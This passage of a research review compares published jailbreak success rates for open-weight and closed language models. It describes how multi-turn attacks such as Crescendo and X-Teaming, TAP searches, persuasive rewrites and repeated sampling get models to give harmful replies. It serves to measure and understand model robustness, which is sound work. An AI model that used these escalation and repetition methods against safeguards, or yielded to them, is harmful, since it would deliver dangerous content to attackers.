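| Attacker trained against Llama-3.1-8B (July 2026) | one conversation, only the last reply counts | HarmBench classifier | 1.2 to 3.6 |
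| Attacker trained against GPT-OSS-20b (July 2026) | three conversations of up to 5 turns, any reply counts | HarmBench classifier | 88 to 96 |

The ranges in the last two rows cover different sets of requests and different training settings. The rows also differ in how many replies could count as a success, so training doesn't explain the whole jump from about 2% to over 88%. It probably explains most of it, because fifteen independent chances at 2% each would give only about a 26% chance of at least one success.

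A low success rate for an attack built for other models is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. An attacker who can practice on the target, as anyone can with downloaded weights, may do far better. Park and colleagues' attackers were even more effective against older models. With three conversations per request, the better of their two main versions averaged a 98.26% success rate on four small open-weight models from 2024.

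The two Gemma 3 results are harder to reconcile. At Cisco's success rate of 25.86%, at least one of three tries would succeed only 59% of the time, while Young measured 100%. But Cisco tested the version with 1 billion parameters, and Young tested the version with 12 billion. The smaller model may often have failed to produce an answer good enough to count, so its low rate may reflect limited ability as much as safety training. Testing both sizes with the same attack would show whether size explains the difference.

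### Open-weight models of 2026

Published multi-turn rates for the newest open-weight models are scarce. The most detailed are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *SEMA-AUTO* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for eleven multi-turn attacks on this model, using 159 HarmBench requests, the same number as in MT-JailBench. Each attack got one try per request, and the HarmBench classifier judged the replies. Four of the attacks use specially trained attackers, none of which had been trained on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

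| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Last reply harmful (%) | Any of the first ten replies harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto | 66.7 | 74.8 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | 53.5 | 71.1 |
| SEMA | 43.4 | 67.9 |
| X-Teaming | 37.7 | 48.1 |
| Crescendo | 30.8 | 35.2 |
| TRACE | 30.2 | 32.7 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 28.9 | 37.7 |
| ActorAttack | 11.5 | 19.9 |
| TROJail | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Chain of Attack | 8.2 | 8.3 |
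| GOAT | 7.5 | 47.8 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash looks either fairly safe or quite unsafe, depending on the attack. The median rate of harmful output is about 30% when only the last reply counts. By that measure GOAT is the weakest attack, at 7.5%, but it got a harmful reply at some point in 47.8% of its conversations. The higher figure is more relevant for someone who wants the harmful content.

Cisco found that the choice of strategy matters much less than the choice of model, but it had one program carry out all five strategies with the same attacking model and budget. Feng and colleagues compared separately built attacks, which differ in their planning, attacking models and use of replies. Those differences seem to matter much more than the general style of the conversation, which would explain why the two findings appear to conflict.

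Which of two models looks safer can depend on the attack. On the same requests and with the same judge, X-Teaming succeeded less often against GPT-OSS-120b than against DeepSeek-V4-Flash (17.0% compared with 37.7%), but Crescendo succeeded more often against GPT-OSS-120b (47.2% compared with 30.8%). Both gaps are larger than chance would explain. Multi-turn success rates against GPT-OSS-120b ranged from 1.3% for GOAT to 80.5% for a version of SEMA-Auto trained against that model.

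Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. Feng and colleagues measured a 25.8% success rate for Chain of Attack on Llama-3.1-8B with one try. Park and colleagues report 2.5% for the same attack and model with three tries, a figure they took from an earlier paper. More tries should raise the rate, so the gap must come from how each team set up the attack or which requests it used. Feng and colleagues could not reproduce Chain of Attack's original judge and used a different one.

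Some evidence covers larger models from 2026, but it mixes multi-turn and single-turn attacks. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (July 2026) used an adaptive attacker, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which made 12 attempts to jailbreak each model and 12 more to get plainly harmful content. An attack counted as a success only if it worked again on a second run and passed a review for false alarms.

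Across both sets, 18 of 24 attempts succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Pro, 11 against Kimi K2.6 and 10 against Nemotron 3 Ultra. The 95% confidence intervals for DeepSeek V4 Pro (roughly 55% to 88%) and Nemotron 3 Ultra (roughly 25% to 61%) overlap, so the test is too small to rank the models. The attacker also chose its attempts based on each model's known weaknesses. Superagent.sh, which wrote the study for the cloud company Ubicloud, recommends adding a layer of guardrails.

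Ubicloud's study also counts harmful content in the model's visible reasoning, even if the final answer is a refusal, so its rates are not comparable with those from tests that judge only the answer. Counting the reasoning makes sense for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can read it.

The same models did much better against fixed prompts. In Ubicloud's study, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 93.5 out of 100 for resistance to a standard set of published jailbreaks, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 99.5, and Kimi K2.6 scored 100.

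A larger single-turn test had similar results. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models in October 2026, first plainly and then using eleven known attacks. The average rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the attacks, but it fell for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Maple and colleagues say possible reasons include real robustness, a failure to understand the disguised requests, and refusals triggered by the style of a jailbreak rather than its content. Training a model to recognize known jailbreaks would lower its rate on this test but might not help against an attacker who changes approach partway through a conversation.

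In August 2026, *aiXamine* (2026) reported that four Qwen3.5 models resisted 97% to 98% of attacks by PAIR, an adaptive attack that makes repeated attempts, while the older DeepSeek-R1 resisted only 11%. These are not multi-turn rates, so they don't show whether Qwen3.5 would do better than Qwen3-32B, for which Cisco measured a multi-turn attack success rate of 86.18%.

Government testers have looked at other risks. The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI separately tested GLM-5.2 for agent hijacking, in which text planted in material that an AI agent reads makes it act for an attacker. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of attack than other open-weight models but fewer than closed American ones.

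Cisco now runs a public leaderboard that is more up to date than its 2025 study. The leaderboard's multi-turn tests include GLM 5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, but not DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, Gemma 4 or Qwen 3.8. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who introduced the leaderboard, say Cisco tests models without added guardrails, although some cloud providers have filters that testers can't switch off.

The leaderboard's overall score is the average of a model's single-turn and multi-turn resistance, so it can hide a serious weakness in one of them. At its November 2025 rates, Qwen3-32B would score 50.6%, which the leaderboard would label "Fair", even though 86% of the multi-turn attacks succeeded.

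## How often do closed frontier models give in?

Closed models vary at least as widely as open-weight ones. In Cisco's test of 15 closed models, published in May 2026, multi-turn attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the most resistant model and 88% against the least resistant. A later study of three Claude models measured success rates of about 3% to 8%, with the highest rate against the newest model, but it did not use multi-turn attacks. Attackers trained against a particular model have had much higher success rates than most of these.

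### Cisco's fifteen models

Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in all. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows the share of multi-turn attacks that succeeded. Most of these models now have successors.

| Model | Developer | Multi-turn ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 7.89 |
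| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 12.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | 12.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 12.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 13.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 13.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 16.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 24.68 |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 28.87 |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 30.85 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | xAI | 43.47 |
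| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | xAI | 88.30 |

The mean is 27.5% but the median is 16.2%, because Gemini 3 Pro and the two Grok settings raise the mean. Seven models fall between 11% and 17%: the five Claude models and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4.

Single-turn results alone would have hidden much of the difference between models in conversation. The Claude models gave in to 2.19% to 3.64% of single-turn prompts and GPT-5.4 to 2.74%, so they looked about equally safe, but in conversation GPT-5.4 gave in more often than any Claude model. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18.10% on single prompts to 73.35% in conversation. Amazon's three models gave in less often in conversation than on single prompts.

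This also affects the ranking on Cisco's public leaderboard, which averages single-turn and multi-turn resistance. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first in May 2026, according to The Deep View's *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*. At the rates in Cisco's study, it would score 93.3 out of 100. Nova 2 Lite would score 79.0, despite having the lowest multi-turn rate, because it gave in to 34.05% of the single-turn prompts.

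Only Amazon's newer model was clearly better than its predecessor, with the multi-turn rate falling from 28.87% for Nova Lite to 7.89% for Nova 2 Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate 5.0 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, but this difference may be due to chance. It exceeds the margin of error if every attack is independent (about 4.4 points) but not if attacks in the same conversation are moderately related (about 6.4 points).

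In a blog post about the results, Conley and Chang suggest that a developer's priorities partly explain the gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates. They found that the gap tended to be wider for companies that publicly emphasize capability than for those that emphasize safety. This is weak evidence, since the test covered five companies and only one Google model. The gap also varied within OpenAI, from 22 points for GPT-5.4 to less than 13 for its two smaller versions.

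### Strategies and subjects

The five attack families differed by only about 10 points overall, but the more resistant models, including Claude Opus 4.5, varied noticeably from one family to another. Conley and Chang therefore recommend that developers publish a separate rate for each family. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did badly against all five. The comparison leaves out a sixth family because it had too few attacks.

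The subject of the request mattered more. Among subjects with at least 50 attacks across all the models, success rates ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats (2 of 54) to 61.33% for murder (46 of 75). Other high rates included:

- human exploitation, 56.00%
- forest exploitation, 50.67%
- branded content, 48.00%
- prompt extraction, in which the attacker tries to obtain the model's hidden instructions, 41.33%.

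Each of these percentages comes from 75 attacks, or about five per model. The margin of error for a subject as a whole is about 11 points. So few attacks per model can't show which model is weakest on which subject, because a single success would move a model's rate by 20 points.

The overall rate therefore depends heavily on Cisco's mix of subjects. Conley and Chang also deliberately chose difficult prompts on violence and self-harm, which helps explain the high rate for murder.

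### How reliable are Cisco's percentages?

Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing data and did not recheck them. They do not report how much of the judging was automatic, how often reviewers agreed, which model carried out the attacks, or any limit on turns.

Gaps like these are one reason *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, does not compare published multi-turn rates directly. For example, Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025), a quick test on the day of the model's release, found a multi-turn success rate of 78.5%, more than three times Cisco's 23.50%. Promptfoo's single-turn jailbreaks succeeded 61.0% of the time, while Cisco's single-turn prompts succeeded only 4.74%, close to the 4.3% Promptfoo measured with no jailbreak. The two companies used different requests, but Cisco's single-turn prompts may have been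 weak against this model.

Cisco's comparisons between models are more reliable than its absolute rates because every model faced the same test. The unknown judge could still have scored some models more harshly than others, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 11% and 88%.

### Three Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three more recent Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests on 55 topics.

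The study tested all three models with two of its attacks, neither of which is multi-turn. In TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a repeated-attempt attack, an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, a scoring model rates the replies, and the attacking model develops the most promising versions for up to three rounds. PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) rewrites the request once to be more persuasive, without feedback.

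Franco ran each attack on every request, making 15,652 attempts per model. One TAP attempt is a whole search, which can include many prompts. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful. The judges were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max.

| Success rate (%) | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
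|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| PAP | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Both attacks | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Both, if one judge is enough | 10.39 | 4.45 | 9.91 |
| Both, if all five judges must agree | 1.37 | 0.82 | 4.11 |
| TAP, answered attempts only | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| PAP, answered attempts only | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, gave in most often, about three times as often as Fable 5, the model it replaced. With so many attempts, chance can't explain the difference. Most of the increase came from PAP, an attack that uses a single persuasive prompt. Its success rate rose from 0.42% against Fable 5 to 7.63% against Fable 5.1, almost as high as that of a full search.

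### Did the model get worse, or did the attacker get better?

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, with a different attacker. Qwen3-32B wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote those on Fable 5.1, with both attackers in versions without safety restrictions. Some of the increase may therefore come from a better attacker.

Franco gives several reasons to think that the attacker does not explain the whole increase. One is that a better attacker should help about equally with PAP and TAP, but the success rate rose much more for PAP. This argument is not very strong, because PAP depends entirely on the quality of one prompt, while TAP gives even a mediocre writer several chances, so a better writer could plausibly gain more on PAP.

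Another of Franco's reasons is more convincing. On child safety, TAP's success rate fell from 10.17% against Fable 5 to 5.49% against Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker would not lower the success rate, so the model must have changed, at least on this subject. Franco concludes that the direction of the overall change is credible but its size is not. Franco has not run the new attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question.

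Anthropic's own tests also suggest a decline. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In multi-turn tests, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5. These results are consistent with a weakness mainly on single prompts, although Anthropic's tests and Franco's may not measure the same thing.

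### Refusals, filters and judges

Fable 5 had a low attack success rate partly because it often gave no answer. It returned an empty reply to 43.9% of all attempts, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8 and 23.6% for Fable 5.1. An attack's overall success rate is the share of attempts the model answers multiplied by the success rate among those answers. Under TAP, Opus 4.8 answered about 84% of attempts and Fable 5 about 52%. Among answered attempts, the success rates were nearly equal, at 10.13% and 9.74%.

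Franco treats the empty replies as the model declining to engage, but they look more like the work of a filter, because a trained refusal usually contains words. Anthropic says that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. These could also explain the two Fable models' low attack success rates on cybersecurity, which were 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1, compared with 9.24% for Opus 4.8. The Fable rates may therefore reflect Anthropic's filters as well as the models' training, and may be higher without the filters.

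Counting only answered attempts doesn't fully solve this problem, because each model answered a different set of prompts, and a filter that blocks the most dangerous prompts leaves only less dangerous ones. The PAP results are clearer because the models still differed by more than a factor of ten after Franco removed the empty replies.

The choice of judges also affects the result. Of 6,840 replies that an automatic scorer had flagged, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled only 20.0% harmful, while the other four judges each labeled between 58.3% and 66.5% harmful. When Gemini did not label a reply harmful, the other four all had to do so for the attempt to count. Fable 5 had the lowest rate however many judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two judges were enough, but a lower rate when three or more had to agree.

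Nobody has checked a large sample of these verdicts by hand. Franco read some of the Fable 5.1 replies that all five judges had marked as harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal or a warning, but most of those went on to provide what the attacker wanted. One reply condemned emotional abuse and then listed manipulation tactics as things to recognize. In *SARSteer*, replies of a similar form were false alarms because only harmless information followed the refusal, so a judge has to read the whole reply to tell the two kinds apart.

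The panel also never saw replies that the scorer had missed, so real successes may be absent from the count.

### Developers' tests of newer models

Neither Cisco nor Franco tested today's strongest closed models: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The developers' own reports on these models' recent predecessors give some idea of the trend.

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on capabilities and safety, with each new model. The summaries in its 2026 cards mostly describe multi-turn results as similar to those of earlier models:

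- In June, Anthropic found Sonnet 5 comparable to Sonnet 4.6 overall, though it tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation.
- In July, Anthropic found Opus 5 in line with Opus 4.8. It did better in a new multi-turn test on elections, but its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted when users asked how to make a risky activity safer.
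- In September came the result for Mythos 5.1, which was about level with Mythos 5.

On Anthropic's tests, resistance in multi-turn conversations changed little across these releases. If that also held on Cisco's test, Sonnet 5's rate would be near Sonnet 4.6's 13.36%. This is only a guess, because two models can do equally well on one set of conversations and differ on another.

Anthropic also found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. Developers who use the models without such instructions get behavior closer to the baseline.

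In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks for cyberattack assistance, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In October 2026, Feng and colleagues reported on attackers trained against four hardened models, three of them closed. These attackers succeeded on an average of 59.6% of HarmBench requests, and on 38.4% against GPT-6 Astra. Attacks without such training mostly failed.

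### What low rates on standard attacks mean

A low rate on standard attacks shows that a model resists techniques that many people could find and copy. Franco also tested fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces. These succeeded in 97 of 93,912 attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, or about 0.1%.

Resistance also makes attacks more expensive. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", defined as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts on chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. It tested the models with their developers' safeguards switched on, so the results describe whole systems rather than the models alone.

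In FAR.AI's test, breaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every area and $24 for cyberattacks alone, while breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. That would stop many casual attackers, but not a well-funded group. Models from xAI and Google also gave in most often in Cisco's test, which suggests that the difference between developers is real.

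FAR.AI says a clean result does not prove that a model is secure, because it tested only some of the possible attacks and assumed an attacker with little skill. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

Different attackers find different weaknesses, so a test with only one attacker misses some. *Adaptive Adversaries* tested models in 21 scenarios with repeated-attempt attacks of up to 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but their weaknesses differed sharply.

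An average over many subjects can also hide a serious problem. An attacker needs help with one subject and doesn't care how the model handles the rest. All three models in Franco's study had at least one subject on which the two attacks succeeded much more often than average:

| Model | Average over all subjects (%) | One of its weakest subjects | Rate on that subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76 | phishing and ransomware | 26.7 |
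| Fable 5 | 2.72 | misinformation | 21.7 |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19 | psychological manipulation | 45.6 |

Of the three models, Fable 5 had the lowest average rate but the highest rate on misinformation. An operator might therefore choose a different model for a news service than for programmers.

A low harm rate can also come from refusing too much, which makes a model less useful to ordinary users. A model that refused everything would have a harm rate of zero. Franco did not test how often the three models refused harmless requests, and Fable 5's many empty replies would be much less impressive if it also left harmless requests unanswered. Testers can check this by sending harmless requests on the same subjects and reporting the refusal rate alongside the harm rate.

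These percentages are also hard to turn into an amount of harm. They apply to attacks, and most conversations are not attacks. This weakens Franco's argument that, with millions of interactions a day, even a low success rate would produce a steady stream of harmful replies. If 1,000 people a day tried TAP on a similar mix of requests, a 5% rate would mean about 50 successes. Estimating the real number would require knowing how many people attack a model, what they ask for and how long they keep trying, none of which these tests measure.

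## Is it the conversation or the number of attempts that breaks the model?

Both the conversation and the number of attempts probably matter. Repetition alone could produce much of the gap between published single-turn and multi-turn rates, because a model that refuses a request once may answer it on the next try. There is also some evidence that a well-built conversation works better than the same number of unconnected tries. Most published tests change several things at once, so they can't show how much each effect contributes.

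### Two explanations

According to the conversation explanation, the history itself makes the model less likely to refuse, because each message looks harmless and the model builds on its earlier answers. In the bookshop example, an assistant that has already discussed every suspect's alibi only has to continue in the same direction. If this explanation is right, the model should refuse the same final message more often when it is sent without the history.

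According to the repetition explanation, extra turns help an attacker only because they allow more tries. The model's replies are partly random, and a new wording may work where the last one failed. If this is right, an attacker who opened a fresh chat for every try would do just as well.

The difference matters for defense because a monitor that reads whole conversations can catch an aim that emerges over several messages, but it can't connect attempts the attacker makes in separate chats.

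### What repetition alone would produce

In Cisco's test of open-weight models, single-turn attacks succeeded about 13% of the time on average. If each try has that chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five independent tries is $1 - 0.87^5$, or about 50%. It rises to 62% with seven tries and 67% with eight. Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded 64% of the time on average, in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. On these averages, repetition could explain the whole gap between the single-turn and multi-turn rates.

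But this calculation assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. If half the requests succeed 26% of the time and the other half never do, the average for one try is still 13%, but five tries give only about 39%, and no number of tries can raise the rate above 50%.

In general, if request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ on each try, the expected rate over $n$ requests after $k$ independent tries is

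$$\text{ASR}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

| Tries per request | All requests succeed at 13% (%) | Half succeed at 26%, half never (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 50.2 | 38.9 |
| 10 | 75.2 | 47.5 |
| 20 | 93.8 | 49.9 |

For a given average success rate on one try, the rate after several independent tries is highest when all requests are equally likely to succeed. The equal-odds calculation therefore gives the highest rate that independent repetition alone can produce. If a multi-turn rate is higher, something else must contribute, such as the conversation, a better attacker or easier requests.

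Some of the models Cisco tested seem to be above that ceiling. Going from the single-turn rate to the multi-turn rate would take about 8 equally effective tries for GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek V3.1, but 11 for Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3, 12 for Phi-4 and 15 for Qwen3-32B. The numbers for the last four models exceed the average length of the conversations, and some turns probably went to harmless preparation. This suggests that repetition doesn't fully explain the increase, but the evidence is weak because Cisco used different prompts in its single-turn and multi-turn tests.

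### Attacks that only repeat

Attacks with no conversation history can reach very high success rates. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three single-turn attacks up to 1,000 times on each of 159 HarmBench requests. One of them, Jailbreak-R1, uses a model trained to write attack prompts. It succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini on 83.7% of requests within 20 tries, 93.3% within 50 and 99.97% within 1,000, as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

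The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the letters of a prompt at first succeeded less often than a trained attacker called ADV-LLM, but overtook it by the fifteenth try. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%. A multi-turn attack that gets many tries could likewise overtake a single-turn attack that gets one, even if the conversation itself didn't help.

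A request that fails 100 times in a row may still succeed in the next 900 tries. Feng and colleagues estimated each $p_i$ from 100 tries, so such a request got an estimate of zero. With these estimates, the formula above predicted a rate of 77.2% after 1,000 tries for the random changes, well below the actual 92.6%.

Their own method fits a smooth curve, a Beta distribution, to the spread of the $p_i$. For large $k$ this gives approximately

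$$\text{ASR}(k) \approx 1 - C\,k^{-a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the attack, the model, the judge and the set of requests. If $a$ is 0.4, for example, ten times as many tries leave about 40% as many requests unbroken. That is much slower than the equal-odds formula predicts, because the remaining requests are the hard ones. The method cut the average prediction error from 12.0 points to 1.7.

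### The same conversation, run ten times

*MultiBreak* measured the effect of repetition on multi-turn attacks more directly. Its user messages are scripted, so every try uses the same messages in the same order and only the model's replies vary. Any increase in attack success between the first try and the tenth must therefore come from chance in the replies or the judging, not from better user messages.

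The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on *MultiBreak* and four older collections of conversations, with Llama Guard as judge. The last column shows the expected success rate after ten tries if every conversation in a collection had the same chance of success.

| Collection | 1 try (%) | 5 tries (%) | 10 tries (%) | 10 tries at equal odds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 6.3 | 16.9 | 23.8 | 47.8 |
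| RedQueen | 7.0 | 21.2 | 33.6 | 51.6 |
| SafeDialBench | 11.8 | 26.7 | 35.3 | 71.5 |
| MHJ | 48.8 | 71.9 | 77.5 | 99.9 |
| *MultiBreak* | 68.2 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 100.0 |

Repeated attempts raised the success rate substantially in every collection. For RedQueen, ten tries raised it almost fivefold. But all the rates stayed below the prediction that assumes every conversation is equally likely to work, as expected if some conversations work often and others almost never.

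Judge errors could account for part of the increase in the weaker collections. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, Llama Guard agreed with human labels 93% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless replies. If those errors were independent, ten tries would produce at least one false alarm in about 22% of conversations where every reply was harmless, which is nearly as high as CoSafe's whole ten-try rate. The real figure is probably lower, since a judge that correctly passes one reply is likely to pass a similar one.

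Other models show the same pattern to different degrees. On GPT-4.1-mini, with the same judge, *MultiBreak*'s rate rose from 74.8% to 88.4% over ten tries, while CoSafe's rose only from 1.9% to 4.4%. Repetition adds little when the model reliably handles nearly every conversation in a collection well.

As a check, the researchers repeated the test on a subsample with the model's temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Replies should then be nearly identical across tries, so extra tries should barely raise the rate. Yet Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 58.8% with one try to 86.5% with five. Small numerical differences between runs can change a reply even at zero temperature, but this seems a large increase for them to explain. The paper presents the check as evidence that the rates are stable and doesn't discuss the increase.

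Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that when one multi-turn method beats another, the reason may simply be a larger search budget.

Conversations may still help attackers. Every try in *MultiBreak* includes a full conversation, so the ten-try results measure the effect of repeated tries, not the effect of using a conversation instead of a single message.

### Evidence that the conversation matters

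*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of multi-turn attacks that includes its own experiments, provides the most direct comparison. The experiments varied how an attack develops its aim over a conversation, and compared this with matched increases in text length and number of queries. Success depended more on how the attack was organized than on text length or the number of queries. The experiments covered attacks that escalate within one conversation or refine one strategy, not those that branch or split the task across chats. A better-organized attack may also contain better-worded messages, so the result is evidence that repetition alone doesn't explain success, but it doesn't prove that the model's memory is the cause.

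In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) took the final harmful reply from each of five successful Crescendo conversations and ran it, unchanged, through Llama-3-8B with varying amounts of the preceding conversation. They used a classifier to label the model's internal representation of each piece of the reply as harmful or benign. The more of the conversation they included, the fewer pieces the classifier labeled harmful. The sharpest drop usually came when they added one earlier turn.

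Putting the whole transcript into a single user message had almost the same effect. The content of the history therefore seems to matter, rather than whether the model produced it turn by turn. That supports the conversation explanation, but it also suggests that a long single prompt could exploit the same weakness. The study is small, the model dates from 2024, and a change in internal representation is not the same as a change in the refusal rate.

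Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how much of the conversation history a successful attack needs. They removed the earliest user messages, sent the rest in a new conversation, and let the model generate new replies. They then found the shortest sequence of final messages that received the same score from the judge.

On average, about half the messages in a successful attack were enough to break the model. In 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming on Llama-3.3-70B, the average was 51%, or between two and three messages. In two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough in roughly 54% of X-Teaming's successes, and in 64% of those by TROJail, a trained attacker, on Llama-3.1-8B.

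Once the attacker has found the right messages, about half of the conversation history can be removed, though the rest still matters. The method may understate how much history an attack needs. The model generates new replies for each shortened conversation, so one lucky reply is enough to make the removed messages look unnecessary.

Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may have needed the removed turns to discover the later messages. This suggests that the conversation can help by giving the attacker information, apart from any effect it has on the model. A refusal can reveal which wording caused the problem, and a partial answer can suggest what to ask next. An attacker can learn the same things across separate chats, as in repeated-attempt attacks.

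In a small test, *MultiBreak* compared the original single prompts with scripted conversations on 50 new harmful requests that had not been selected for earlier success. Each format got one try per request.

| Target model | Single prompt (%) | 2 to 6 turns (%) | 7 to 10 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

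The conversations succeeded more often than the single prompts on all three models, but going beyond six turns made little consistent difference. With 50 requests, the single-prompt rates have margins of error of about 8 to 10 percentage points. The improvement may also come from the wording of the conversations, since a trained attacker wrote them. Still, these modest gains are probably a better guide to the effect of conversation than the much larger gains from prompts chosen because they had worked.

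Conversation history has a clearer effect in research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user who is wrong. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) measured the gap between a model's answers after a user pressured it and its answers in a clean conversation. The average gap was 0.462 with the full history, 0.278 after the testers removed the stronger pressure, and 0.001 after they removed all of it. Sycophancy isn't the same as answering a harmful request, but the result shows that earlier messages can change a model's answers and that removing those messages can undo the change.

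### When a conversation makes refusal firmer

In a small test, *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found that successes became less common as a conversation went on, the opposite of what should happen if sustained pressure wore models down. An attacking model pursued five harmful aims against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each pairing of aim and model. The same three models scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a reply counted as a success if two of them gave it at least 4.

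The attack succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times on the first message. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused the first message but complied after the attacker described the request differently. The other 11 conversations ran for all ten rounds, and by the later rounds their scores had settled at refusal.

This pattern doesn't fit simple repetition either. Three of the 15 first messages succeeded, a rate of 20%. If every later round had also had a 20% chance, about ten of the other 12 conversations would have succeeded by round ten, but only one did. The most likely explanation is that the requests differ in difficulty, so the easy ones succeed immediately and only the hard ones remain for later rounds.

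Earlier refusals may also make later ones more likely. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model continues the patterns in its own transcript, including a pattern of refusals. Starting a new chat could therefore work better for an attacker than continuing one in which the model keeps refusing.

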